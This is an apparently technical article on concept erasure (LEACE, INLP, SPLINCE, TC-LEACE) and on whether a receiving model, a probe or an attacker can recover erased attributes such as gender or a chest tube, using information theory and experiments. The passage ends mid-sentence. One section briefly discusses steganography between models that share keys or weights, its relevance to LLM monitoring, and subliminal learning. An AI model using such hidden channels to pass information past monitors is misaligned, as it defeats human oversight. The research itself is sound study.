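# Can a Receiving Model Reconstruct Information Erased from a Sender's Representations?

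## How erased information can still reach a receiver

Concept erasure is the practice of editing a neural network's internal state so that a classifier can no longer extract a chosen piece of information from it, such as a person's gender. Engineers use it to keep a model from acting on a protected attribute, and researchers use it to test whether a model relies on a concept by removing the concept and observing what changes. Both uses concern the edited network, but its later layers still compute with the edited state, the model writes text from it, and other models may read that text or train on it. The classifier test does not establish whether these later layers or other models can recover the concept.

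Suppose a language model screens job applications. It reads a CV, an editing step removes gender from the model's hidden state, and the model writes a short summary of the candidate. A second model receives the summary and guesses the candidate's gender. The first model is the sender, the editing step is the eraser, the second model is the receiver, and gender is the concept, written $Z$. The sender's own layers after the eraser are also receivers, as are a copy of the sender and a new model trained on the sender's text.

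In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the representations of gender and race in models that decide whom to interview. They averaged the hidden states for each of two groups, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and at each layer moved the hidden states to the midpoint along that direction. Gaps in interview rates, which had reached 12% in realistic prompts, fell below 2.5%. They measured the sender's own yes-or-no decision, not whether a second model could guess gender from text the sender wrote.

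In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German CVs from 30 anonymous job profiles, each paired with the same 40 names. They then deleted the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a simple word-count classifier to guess whether the name had been a man's or a woman's. It was right 82.5% of the time for CVs by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for CVs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for random guessing. The classifier could do this because the models chose different words for men and women. For example, they tended to call a woman a *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, and to use other words for a man. Guesses about whether the name was German or Turkish stayed close to chance. The writing model saw the full name and only the text was cleaned, so the experiment tests whether a receiver can recover erased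 information from the remaining words, but not whether it can do so after erasure from hidden states.

Summaries may leak less information than CVs written from scratch. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) compared model-written summaries of CVs that differed only in signals of gender or race, and found almost no significant gender differences on its automated measures. This result doesn't rule out leakage, because a classifier trained to detect gender can pick up wording habits that a few general measures miss.

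### Where a concept sits inside a language model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the representation, also called an activation or hidden state. Each layer in turn adds its result to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

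Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time, and an attention part, which reads the current position and all earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), an attention head assigns a weight to each position it can read, gathers information from those with high weight, and writes the result into the vector at the current position.

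Information about gender in a CV is spread across many vectors. There is a trace of it at the first name, another at a later "she", and perhaps another at the mention of a women's chess club, and each of these positions has a vector at every layer. An eraser changes only some of these vectors.

To check whether a vector contains a concept, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on it. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the vector's entries and compare it with a threshold. A probe trained before the erasure may fail afterwards only because the edit changed the numbers it relied on. A refitted probe, which is trained on the edited vectors, has a better chance of finding any information that remains.

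Copies of a model share all their weights, so a given vector plays the same role in each, which makes a copy unusually well suited to be the receiver. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) studies methods that insert one model's hidden states into another, the verbalizer, which then answers questions about them. One such method, Patchscopes, needs no training when the two models are copies, but needs a learned mapping when they are not. In the paper's tests, training the verbalizer did not make up for using a different model. A trained Llama 3 verbalizer named an athlete's sport correctly 84% of the time from another Llama 3's hidden states, while a trained verbalizer built on Ministral was correct 20% of the time from the same hidden states.

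### What the data processing inequality rules out

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty. The mutual information $I(Z;M)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing a message $M$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. It is zero exactly when $Z$ and $M$ are independent.

Write $X'$ for the sender's edited hidden state and $M$ for the summary. If gender can influence the summary only through $X'$, the three form a chain, $Z \to X' \to M$, and the data processing inequality applies:

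$$I(Z;M) \le I(Z;X').$$

The proof, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives in a few lines, splits the information in $X'$ and $M$ together in two ways:

$$I(Z;X',M) = I(Z;X') + I(Z;M\mid X') = I(Z;M) + I(Z;X'\mid M).$$

Once $X'$ is known, the summary $M$ adds no information about $Z$, so $I(Z;M\mid X') = 0$. It follows that $I(Z;M) = I(Z;X') - I(Z;X'\mid M)$. The subtracted term is never negative, so $M$ can't contain more information about $Z$ than $X'$ does.

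This result holds for any processing, including random choices of wording, provided the randomness is unrelated to $Z$. If an eraser reduced $I(Z;X')$ to zero, no receiver of any size could use the summary alone to predict $Z$ better than a blind guess.

Recovery therefore means that at least one of the premises was false. The information may have remained in the edited representation in a form that the eraser's test could not detect, or it may have reached the receiver by a path that avoids $X'$. The receiver may also have already held the answer, or a key that makes an otherwise uninformative message informative. Several of these can be true at once, and a correct guess alone is not enough to determine which.

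### Codes that a probe cannot read

Most erasers offer guarantees only against linear probes. LEACE, for example, makes the smallest edit after which no linear predictor of $Z$ does better than a constant guess, measured by average loss (a penalty that grows as a prediction gives less weight to the true answer). This condition, called linear guardedness, is weaker than independence from $Z$, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests its erased representations with nonlinear classifiers.

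*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that an ordinary classifier with four output classes can pass on a concept that was guarded against every linear predictor of it. In the paper's example, representations are points on a plane, in four equal clusters, one per quadrant. Women occupy two opposite quadrants and men the other two. The average representation is therefore the same for women and men, so no linear predictor of gender has a lower average loss than a constant guess. (A straight line that cuts off one cluster sorts three of the four correctly, but linear guardedness limits average loss, not the share of right answers.) The quadrant still determines gender, and the classifier can report the quadrant.

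Shannon's measure is of little help in describing this, since it gives the full 1 bit both before and after the quadrant is worked out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced it with a measure that depends on who is reading. Let $V$ be the set of predictors available to the reader, for instance all linear ones. Each predictor $f$ assigns probabilities to the possible values of $Z$ and pays a penalty of $-\log f(Z\mid M)$, which is small when it gave the true value a high probability. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty of the best predictor in the set:

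$$H_V(Z\mid M) = \inf_{f\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Z\mid M)\big].$$

$H_V(Z)$ is the same quantity for predictors that see no message. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

$$I_V(M\to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z\mid M).$$

Usable information cannot be negative, because Xu et al.'s definition always allows the reader to ignore the message. If $V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For the four clusters, a linear reader has 1 bit of uncertainty with or without the message, so the usable information is 0. A reader that can tell quadrants apart has no uncertainty left after seeing the same points, so the usable information is 1 bit.

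Decryption is the standard example of how computation can increase this quantity. Take a text encrypted with RSA, a common scheme with a public key. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted one, so in Shannon's sense the two are equally informative about, say, the topic of the text. For an ordinary language-processing model the encrypted version is noise. If $t$ is the decryption procedure, then

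$$I_V(t(M)\to Z) > I_V(M\to Z) \approx 0,$$

even though $t$ brought in no new facts about the topic. The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same point with pseudorandom generators: a short program turns a secret seed into a long string, and to any observer with realistic computing time and no seed the string looks like pure chance.

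A claim that information has been erased is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which predictors can no longer recover it. *LEACE* (2023) argues that a model cannot use a concept if no predictor in the class $V$ can find it, provided that $V$ is expressive enough relative to the model. A linear probe is much less expressive than the nonlinear layers that usually follow the eraser.

Trained networks contain such remainders. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) tested networks in which further training had suppressed one feature. Linear probes for the feature scored close to chance, but a nonlinear probe made of many small decision trees scored an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.93 for the same kind of probe before the suppression. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The remainder was fragile,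 since random noise at a tenth of the original signal's size lowered the score to about 0.5, while the unsuppressed feature still scored 0.915 under the same noise. Because the suppression came from training rather than an explicit eraser, and the readers were probes, this is evidence that a hidden remainder can exist in a sender, but not that a later layer or a second model uses one.

### Paths around the eraser

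Suppose the eraser removes gender from the vector at the candidate's first name, halfway through the network, so completely that no reader could recover it from that vector. The word "she" further down the CV has its own vector, which the eraser didn't change. At a later layer, an attention head at the last word of the CV can copy gender from that vector into the state used to generate the summary. This is consistent with information theory, because the chain $Z\to X'\to M$ leaves out the path through "she". Gender can also reach the receiver outside the network, for example if the hiring system attaches the original CV to the summary.

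*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) shows how quickly a network can recover erased information. The study erased a measure of how extended an object looks in the sky, so that no linear predictor could do better than a constant. After one attention step, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variation in that measure, compared with 91.2% in the untouched network. Redshift, a measure of how far an object's light has stretched on its way to Earth, recovered only partly, with the loss in the probe's score falling from 0.105 early in the network to 0.054 at the end.

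The astronomy study concludes from this that the edit did not remove the information from which a linear representation can form, and that the measurements do not settle whether the network rebuilt the old representation or made a different one. The measurements also fit two of the explanations above equally well. Attention may have fetched the quantity from somewhere the edit did not reach, or the layer may have decoded it from a nonlinear code in the edited vectors. Editing every position at every layer can separate these explanations, because it leaves the network no unedited copy to fetch from. If the quantity still returns, a nonlinear code becomes the more likely source.

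### What the receiver already holds

A receiver does not start from nothing. It has weights, a training history and often other documents in front of it. All of this is its side information, written $K$. The identity used above to prove the data processing inequality is called the chain rule, and applied to a message and side information it reads:

$$I(Z;M,K) = I(Z;K) + I(Z;M\mid K).$$

The total information about $Z$ available to the receiver is what $K$ already provides plus what the message adds when combined with $K$.

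At one extreme, $K$ already contains the erased information. If the candidate's gender is on file with the receiver, the first term accounts for all of the receiver's information about gender, and the second is zero. The receiver will guess the gender perfectly with or without the summary.

At the other extreme $K$ is a key. Let $Z$ and $K$ be two independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let the message be $M = Z \text{ XOR } K$, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The four cases are equally likely:

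| $Z$ | $K$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A receiver that sees only $M = 0$ knows that the coins match, but $Z$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same holds for $M = 1$, when the coins differ, so $I(Z;M) = 0$. The key alone also gives no information about $Z$, so $I(Z;K) = 0$. A receiver that has both $M$ and $K$ can compute $Z = M \text{ XOR } K$, which makes $I(Z;M\mid K)$ and the total, $I(Z;M,K)$, both equal to 1 bit.

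Unlike an RSA message, which contains the information and would reveal it given enough computation, the XOR message does not contain it. This matters for testing erasers because even the best possible nonlinear probe, refitted on unlimited data, would correctly show that $M$ is independent of $Z$, while a receiver with the key could still recover $Z$ without error.

In steganography, the hiding of information in an ordinary-looking message, the sender and receiver deliberately share a scheme. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) allow the receiver's advantage over an outside reader to come from keys, prior knowledge or computing power. Weights shared by two models may also serve as a key. This is one reason to study subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a teacher's trait from training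 data with no visible connection to that trait.

Mostly, though, the key is knowledge of the world. Karvonen and Marks added a line about a college alumni network to anonymised CVs, naming either a historically Black institution such as Morehouse College or a mostly white one such as Emory University. A reader who has never heard of the colleges can't infer race from that line. The language models knew the colleges, and their interview decisions became racially biased. Similarly, a human reader can infer nothing from one *Fachkraft* in one of the German CVs, but the classifier had trained on hundreds of labelled CVs, and its $K$ was what it learned from them about the models' habits.

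### The no-message baseline

If a receiver can have the answer before it gets the sender's message, a high score does not prove that the message conveyed any information about $Z$. Comparing the score with a no-message baseline shows whether it did. This baseline measures how well the same receiver predicts $Z$ on the same cases, with everything it normally has except the sender's message.

If 95 of every 100 applicants for a midwife vacancy are women, a receiver that has seen the job advertisement can answer "female" every time and be right in 95% of cases. If it is still right in 95% of cases after reading the summaries, it has reconstructed nothing from them. Leininger and Veit's 87.7% is informative because their design fixed the baseline at 50%. Every job profile came with equal numbers of men's and women's names, so a receiver could not infer gender from the job.

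In the notation of usable information, the quantity to report is

$$I_V(M\to Z\mid K) = H_V(Z\mid K) - H_V(Z\mid K,M).$$

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a representation adds to baseline information by training two probes. The first receives the baseline information and the representation, and the second receives the baseline information with a row of zeros in place of the representation. The measure is the first probe's score minus the second's.

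Comparing a probe that sees only the message with one that sees only the baseline can underestimate what the message adds. In the XOR case, each probe scores 0 bits, so the difference is 0, while the conditional measure of Hewitt and his co-authors gives the correct answer of 1 bit. The effect also occurs in real networks, but is milder. For ELMo, an early language model, the difference between the separate probes put the upper layer's advantage over word identity alone at 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech, while the conditional measure put it at 0.20.

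Leaving out the baseline can change a study's conclusion. Li and Ceballos Arroyo's team re-ran tests in which a verbalizer answers factual questions, such as the currency of a country, from another model's hidden states. With Llama 3 in both roles, the better of two methods averaged 64% correct. Llama 3 also averaged 64% when given only the original text, without hidden states. With Ministral, the text-only version scored higher, at 68% against 61%. The text and the verbalizer's own knowledge were therefore enough to produce scores that had looked like evidence that hidden states convey the sender's knowledge. In a further test, the verbalizer had knowledge that the sender lacked, and it presented answers from that knowledge as if they came from the sender's hidden states.

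The right baseline depends on what counts as the message. Li and colleagues wanted to know what hidden states add to the text, so their baseline receiver kept the text. In the hiring example the message is the summary, so the baseline receiver works without it but keeps the job advertisement, its instructions and any other files on the candidate. If the receiver learned its task from summaries labelled with gender, the baseline receiver must be trained separately, on the same labels but without the summaries. Otherwise it may score badly only because its usual input is missing, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to information in the sender's message.

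## What linear erasure removes and what it guarantees

Early attempts to remove a concept, such as gender, from a network's representations trained a second network, the adversary, to extract the concept while the first learned to prevent this. Even when the adversary failed, a newly trained classifier of the same design could often still extract the concept. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) set the more modest goal of preventing only linear classifiers from extracting it.

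Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and takes its weight vector $w$. It then deletes the part of every representation that lies along $w$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

That classifier now gives every input the same score. A new one trained on the edited vectors usually finds another direction that works, so INLP repeats the step until no linear classifier beats guessing. In a test on GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers, a linear classifier at first separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, linear accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

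*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) showed for linear regression that INLP can delete more than necessary. Deleting the direction along which the representation covaries with the concept prevents all linear prediction in one step. INLP instead deletes the direction of the best predictor, which is generally different, so some linear information remains for the next round.

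R-LACE treats erasure as a game in which one player picks a linear predictor to minimize the average loss and the other picks a fixed number of dimensions to delete to maximize it. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" solves this game exactly for regression but finds no exact solution for classification. The possible deletions are also hard to search, because an edit halfway between deleting one dimension and deleting another only shrinks both. R-LACE allows such partial deletions during the search and alternates between improving the predictor and improving the deletion.

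*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a simpler method, deleting only the direction that joins the average representations of the two groups. This blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. A year later, *LEACE* proved why the averages matter and gave a formula for the smallest edit that makes them equal. In an experiment on the language model BERT, with a concept that had many categories, INLP deleted 360 dimensions and LEACE deleted 17.

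### Why equal averages are enough

Let the concept take two values, 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the share of cases with $Z=1$. Write $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ for the average representation in each group. A linear predictor computes a score $a\cdot x+b$, and a loss function $L$ penalises the score according to the true value of $Z$. The guarantee covers every convex loss, meaning every loss for which the penalty on an average score is at most the average of the penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is the logistic loss, which is standard for training classifiers. The central result is

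$$\text{no linear predictor beats the best constant} \iff \mu_0=\mu_1 \iff \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=0.$$

The last two conditions are the same because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}[XZ]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Z]=p\mu_1-p\big(p\mu_1+(1-p)\mu_0\big)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Now suppose that both groups have the same average, $\mu$. Within either group $z$, convexity gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(a\cdot X+b,\,z)\mid Z=z\big]\;\ge\; L(a\cdot\mu+b,\,z).$$

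The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that ignores $x$ and always gives the score $a\cdot\mu+b$. This score is the same for both groups, so averaging over the groups shows that a constant predictor does at least as well as the linear one.

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under the logistic loss, $L(s,z)=\log(1+e^{s})-zs$. The best constant gives $Z=1$ a probability of $p$. At that constant, where all weights $a$ are zero, the gradient of the average loss with respect to $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)X]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. If the covariance were not zero, a small step along it would lower the loss, which contradicts the assumption, so the covariance must be zero.

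Any further linear map keeps equal averages equal, so Ravfogel and his co-authors placed INLP's projection directly before a network's linear last layer and then refitted that layer. The proof no longer applies once a nonlinear operation follows. In the four-cluster example from the previous section, picking the highest-scoring class was enough to make gender recoverable again.

### How LEACE edits a vector

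Many edits make the averages equal, and replacing every vector by zero is one of them. LEACE is the edit with the smallest average squared change, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(X)-X\rVert^2$, among all affine ones (a matrix multiplication plus a constant):

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representation and $W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse when one exists). $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}=\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$.

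Reading from the right, the formula first subtracts the overall average. Multiplying by $W$ then whitens the vector, which means that it changes to coordinates that each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. In these coordinates, $P$ picks out the part of the vector that covaries with the concept. Finally, $W^{+}$ converts this part back to the original coordinates, and LEACE subtracts it from $x$. One line confirms that the result satisfies the guarantee, since $P$ leaves $W\Sigma_{XZ}$ unchanged:

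$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X),Z)=\Sigma_{XZ}-W^{+}PW\Sigma_{XZ}=\Sigma_{XZ}-W^{+}W\Sigma_{XZ}=0.$$

For a two-valued concept the formula becomes easier to picture. Let $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ be the difference between the group averages. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse,

$$r(x)=x-t(x)\,\delta,\qquad t(x)=\frac{\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[x])}{\delta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Every vector moves parallel to the line joining the two averages. The distance depends on $t(x)$, a rescaled version of the best least-squares prediction of the concept from $x$.

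### A two-coordinate example

Suppose each representation has two coordinates and the two groups are equally large. The first coordinate is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, but its mean is $-1$ in the first group and $+1$ in the second. A reader that splits this coordinate at zero identifies the group correctly 84% of the time. The second coordinate has mean 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. The coordinates are independent within each group.

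Over both groups together, the first coordinate has variance $1+1=2$, where the extra 1 comes from the gap between the means. The second has variance $(1+9)/2=5$, and the two are uncorrelated. With $\delta=(2,0)$ and $p=\tfrac12$, this gives

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{XZ}=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Whitening divides the first coordinate by $\sqrt2$ and the second by $\sqrt5$. The whitened covariance with the concept still points along the first coordinate, so $P$ keeps that coordinate and drops the other. Unwhitening undoes the division, and the edit is

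$$r(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,x_2)-(x_1,0)=(0,\,x_2).$$

LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero for everyone. It leaves the second unchanged, so the spread of that coordinate still differs between the groups by a factor of three. The next section shows how an ordinary network layer can use that difference.

Whitening made no difference here because the coordinates were uncorrelated, but it matters when they share noise. Let the first coordinate be $G+N$, where $G$ is $-1$ or $+1$ depending on the group and $N$ is unrelated noise with variance 1, and let the second coordinate be $N$ alone. The best linear predictor subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers $G$ exactly. LEACE removes only $G$ from the first coordinate, so $(G+N,\,N)$ becomes $(N,\,N)$. Deleting the direction between the group averages would give $(0,\,N)$, which also removes noise unrelated to the group and doubles the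 average squared change from 1 to 2. INLP does even worse. Its first round deletes the direction $(1,-1)$ and leaves $G/2+N$ in both coordinates, from which a linear classifier can still predict the group, so a second round deletes the remaining direction and leaves both coordinates at zero.

### Erasers that use labels

LEACE needs concept labels to estimate $\Sigma_{XZ}$, but not to edit a new vector. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a post by the research group behind the method, works out the smallest edit when the eraser also knows the label of the vector in front of it. For two groups the answer is

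$$x' = x+(p-Z)\,\delta,$$

which, with groups of equal size, shifts each group halfway towards the other. In the two-coordinate example, the oracle version adds 1 to the first coordinate in one group and subtracts 1 in the other. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for LEACE, and the ordinary variation of the first coordinate survives.

The oracle eraser can make the concept easier for a nonlinear reader to recover. Suppose a representation has a single coordinate that equals 1 in 40% of cases in one group and 60% in a second, equal-sized group, and 0 otherwise. The best possible reader identifies the group 60% of the time. The oracle eraser adds 0.1 to every value in the first group and subtracts 0.1 from every value in the second, so both averages are now 0.5, as the guarantee requires. But the first group now has the values 0.1 and 1.1, the second has $-0.1$ and 0.9, and a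 nonlinear reader can identify the group every time. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on representations edited in this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the originals. Plain LEACE can't add information about the concept $Z$ because its output depends only on $x$, and by the data processing inequality that output can't contain more information about $Z$ than $x$ did.

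EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* derives an intermediate version, the smallest edit among all functions of $x$, including nonlinear ones. It can edit a vector without its label, but it requires the probability of the concept given each $x$, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

Other erasers use a label for the task that the representation is supposed to serve. Erasing gender from a model that sorts CVs by profession can damage the sorting, since many professions are mostly male or mostly female. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced SPLINCE to limit this damage. It looks for the smallest edit that satisfies two constraints on the matrix $A$ by which it multiplies centred representations:

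$$A\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0,\qquad A\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY},$$

where $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance of the representation with the task label $Y$. The first constraint is LEACE's. The second keeps the linear relation to the task exactly as it was. For a two-valued concept, SPLINCE moves vectors along $\delta$ just as LEACE does, but it chooses the distance $t(x)$ so that it is uncorrelated with the task label.

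Whether this helps depends on the receiver. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. The two erasers delete the same information and differ only in how they arrange the rest. A retrained linear classifier can undo that rearrangement, but a frozen one cannot.

They tested the frozen case on the last layer of Llama models, with prompts about professions, and measured how the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word depended on two scores. One score was for how strongly the profession is stereotyped as male (plumber or nurse), and the other was for whether the word itself has a gender (waiter or waitress). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98 before erasure. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88 and SPLINCE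 to 0.82, where 1 would mean no effect. The factor for the word's actual gender fell from 19.02 to 7.68 under LEACE, but only to 13.43 under SPLINCE. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLINCE raised that factor from 15.71 to 24.27, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that behaviour is preserved. The experiment tests how editing the sender's state changes the sender's own next-word probabilities, and does not involve a second model.

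Erasing a concept while preserving the task requires more distortion when their directions nearly coincide. *Hidden not Deleted* shows that a linear map that deletes one direction and keeps another exactly must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. This bound is about 7 at $\rho=0.99$. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) instead trained a transformation to separate the task from the concept before erasing. Across their datasets and erasers, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of task label and concept by an average of 21.89 points, with a similar amount of leakage.

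### Readers and data outside the guarantee

The GloVe result and the second coordinate of the example show that the guarantee does not cover nonlinear readers. *Null It Out* defined guardedness by accuracy, but the four clusters showed that a linear reader can still be more accurate than guessing when LEACE's condition holds. After LEACE, a reader in the two-coordinate example can make a single straight cut, guessing the more spread-out group when $x_2$ is above about 1.57 and the other group otherwise. It is right 62% of the time.

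The guarantee does not cover AUROC either. Suppose a score is always 0 in the first group, while in the second it is $+1$ three times out of four and $-3$ otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the score is useless for reducing a convex loss, but a random case from the second group outranks one from the first 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that such scores can exist even when the test result is perfect. A linear probe fitted to the same data as the eraser gives every case the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction, and a custodian who runs this check learns only that the formula was applied correctly.

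On new data, equality of the averages is only approximate. The eraser estimates $\delta$ from a finite sample and therefore removes a slightly wrong direction. The same study estimates what remains. For $n$ fitting examples in $d$ dimensions, the squared difference between the averages, measured in whitened coordinates, is about

$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)},$$

provided the original signal was strong compared with the estimation error. For normally distributed groups, this allows a linear score with an AUROC of up to about $\Phi\big(\sqrt{(d-1)/(2np(1-p))}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 balanced examples, that comes to about 0.65. A real attacker would score lower, because the attacker also has to estimate the remaining direction from limited data.

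The study measured the effect on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. It erased attributes from the embeddings (the final representations) of four image models. On the fitting data, linear probes scored exactly 0.5. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Sampling error therefore let linear probes recover some information, but much less than the neural networks did. These estimates assume that the new data come from the same source as the fitting data. If an eraser is fitted to English CVs and then applied to German ones, the theorem gives no bound.

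The theorem also does not cover vectors at other layers or positions. Fitting one eraser to vectors from all positions does not fully solve the position problem, because it makes the averages equal over the whole pool, not at each position. A later section examines what happens when LEACE is repeated at every layer.

### Leakage within task groups

Equality over a whole dataset can hide differences within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a dataset of biographies may be guarded for gender as a whole while a linear classifier can still predict gender among the nurses. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, proves that when the task and the concept are associated, keeping the task information makes this kind of leakage unavoidable.

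The proof needs only averages. Let $Y$ be a task label with values 0 and 1, and suppose that within each task group the erased representation has the same average for both values of $Z$. Call these averages $m_0$ and $m_1$, and let $\pi_z$ be the share of cases with $Y=1$ among those with $Z=z$. The overall average for a given value of $Z$ is then $m_0+\pi_z(m_1-m_0)$, and the two values of $Z$ differ by

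$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

Guardedness over the whole dataset requires this to be zero. If the task and the concept are associated, then $\pi_1\neq\pi_0$, so $m_1=m_0$ and no linear information about the task remains. Therefore, if they are associated and linear information about the task does remain, the averages for the two values of $Z$ must differ within at least one task group. This applies to SPLINCE, which keeps the task information by design. Even without an association, the concept can still leak within groups, because LEACE removes one direction and the concept may lie along different directions in different groups.

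The study's main test simulated a hospital sharing embeddings of chest X-rays so that others could train detectors for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has already had invasive treatment. The data were 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without a tube. The attackers were classifiers trained on erased embeddings from patients with known tube status, then tested on other patients. The experiment therefore tested whether a separate model could recover the erased concept directly from the edited representation.

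The association alone lets anyone who knows the diagnosis predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. An attacker who saw only the LEACE-edited embeddings scored 0.804. This lower score doesn't show that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, because the attacker wasn't also given the diagnosis. Conditional probing was designed to avoid this mistake. The study therefore also gave attackers the diagnosis and scored them only on pairs of patients who shared it, so that the diagnosis alone would score 0.5. The best attacker, usually a neural network, reached 0.771 after LEACE, compared with 0.870 before. A logistic regression, which is linear, reached 0.606.

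Some of that 0.606 is sampling error. To isolate the rest, the study fitted LEACE to the same embeddings that the hospital would release, so that overall guardedness held exactly. The linear attacker still scored 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among patients with one. The proof predicts these weak signals. SPLINCE changed the results for retrained linear readers by at most 0.009.

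The proposed remedy, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), requires zero covariance with the concept within each task group, but no longer across the whole dataset. It uses LEACE's formula with a different target and removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires labels for both the task and the concept, but applying it to a new embedding requires neither. Fitting it to the released embeddings reduced the linear attacker's score to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two groups. By design, the tube remains predictable to the extent that the diagnosis predicts it.

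TC-LEACE's clearest benefit is that it preserves more task performance than LEACE. A linear pneumothorax detector had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. Most of the loss under LEACE came from comparisons between patients with and without tubes. LEACE equalised the two groups' overall averages by making treated cases look healthier, which made them harder to detect than untreated ones. A neural-network detector's AUROC fell by only 0.021 after LEACE, so most of the diagnostic information remained in a form that the linear detector couldn't use.

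The advantage depends on a strong association. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them only weakly associated, the reduction in this kind of damage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the damage. The study also tried an older defence for medical images, meant to hide the treatment, which subtracts from each embedding the part predicted by a regression on the tube label, much as oracle LEACE does. Within diagnosis groups, this defence made the treatment easier to detect, raising the neural-network attacker's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944.

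TC-LEACE does not protect against nonlinear attackers either. On new patients, the best attacker scored 0.767 within diagnosis groups, about the same as after LEACE. When the study fitted TC-LEACE to the released embeddings themselves, linear attackers fell to chance, but a neural network with two hidden layers still scored 0.655.

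## How the next layer makes a nonlinear code readable again

After LEACE, the two-coordinate example has one informative coordinate left. Its average is 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. Suppose the next part of the network is a layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let one unit have a weight of $+1$ on the surviving coordinate $x$ and another a weight of $-1$. Their outputs add up to

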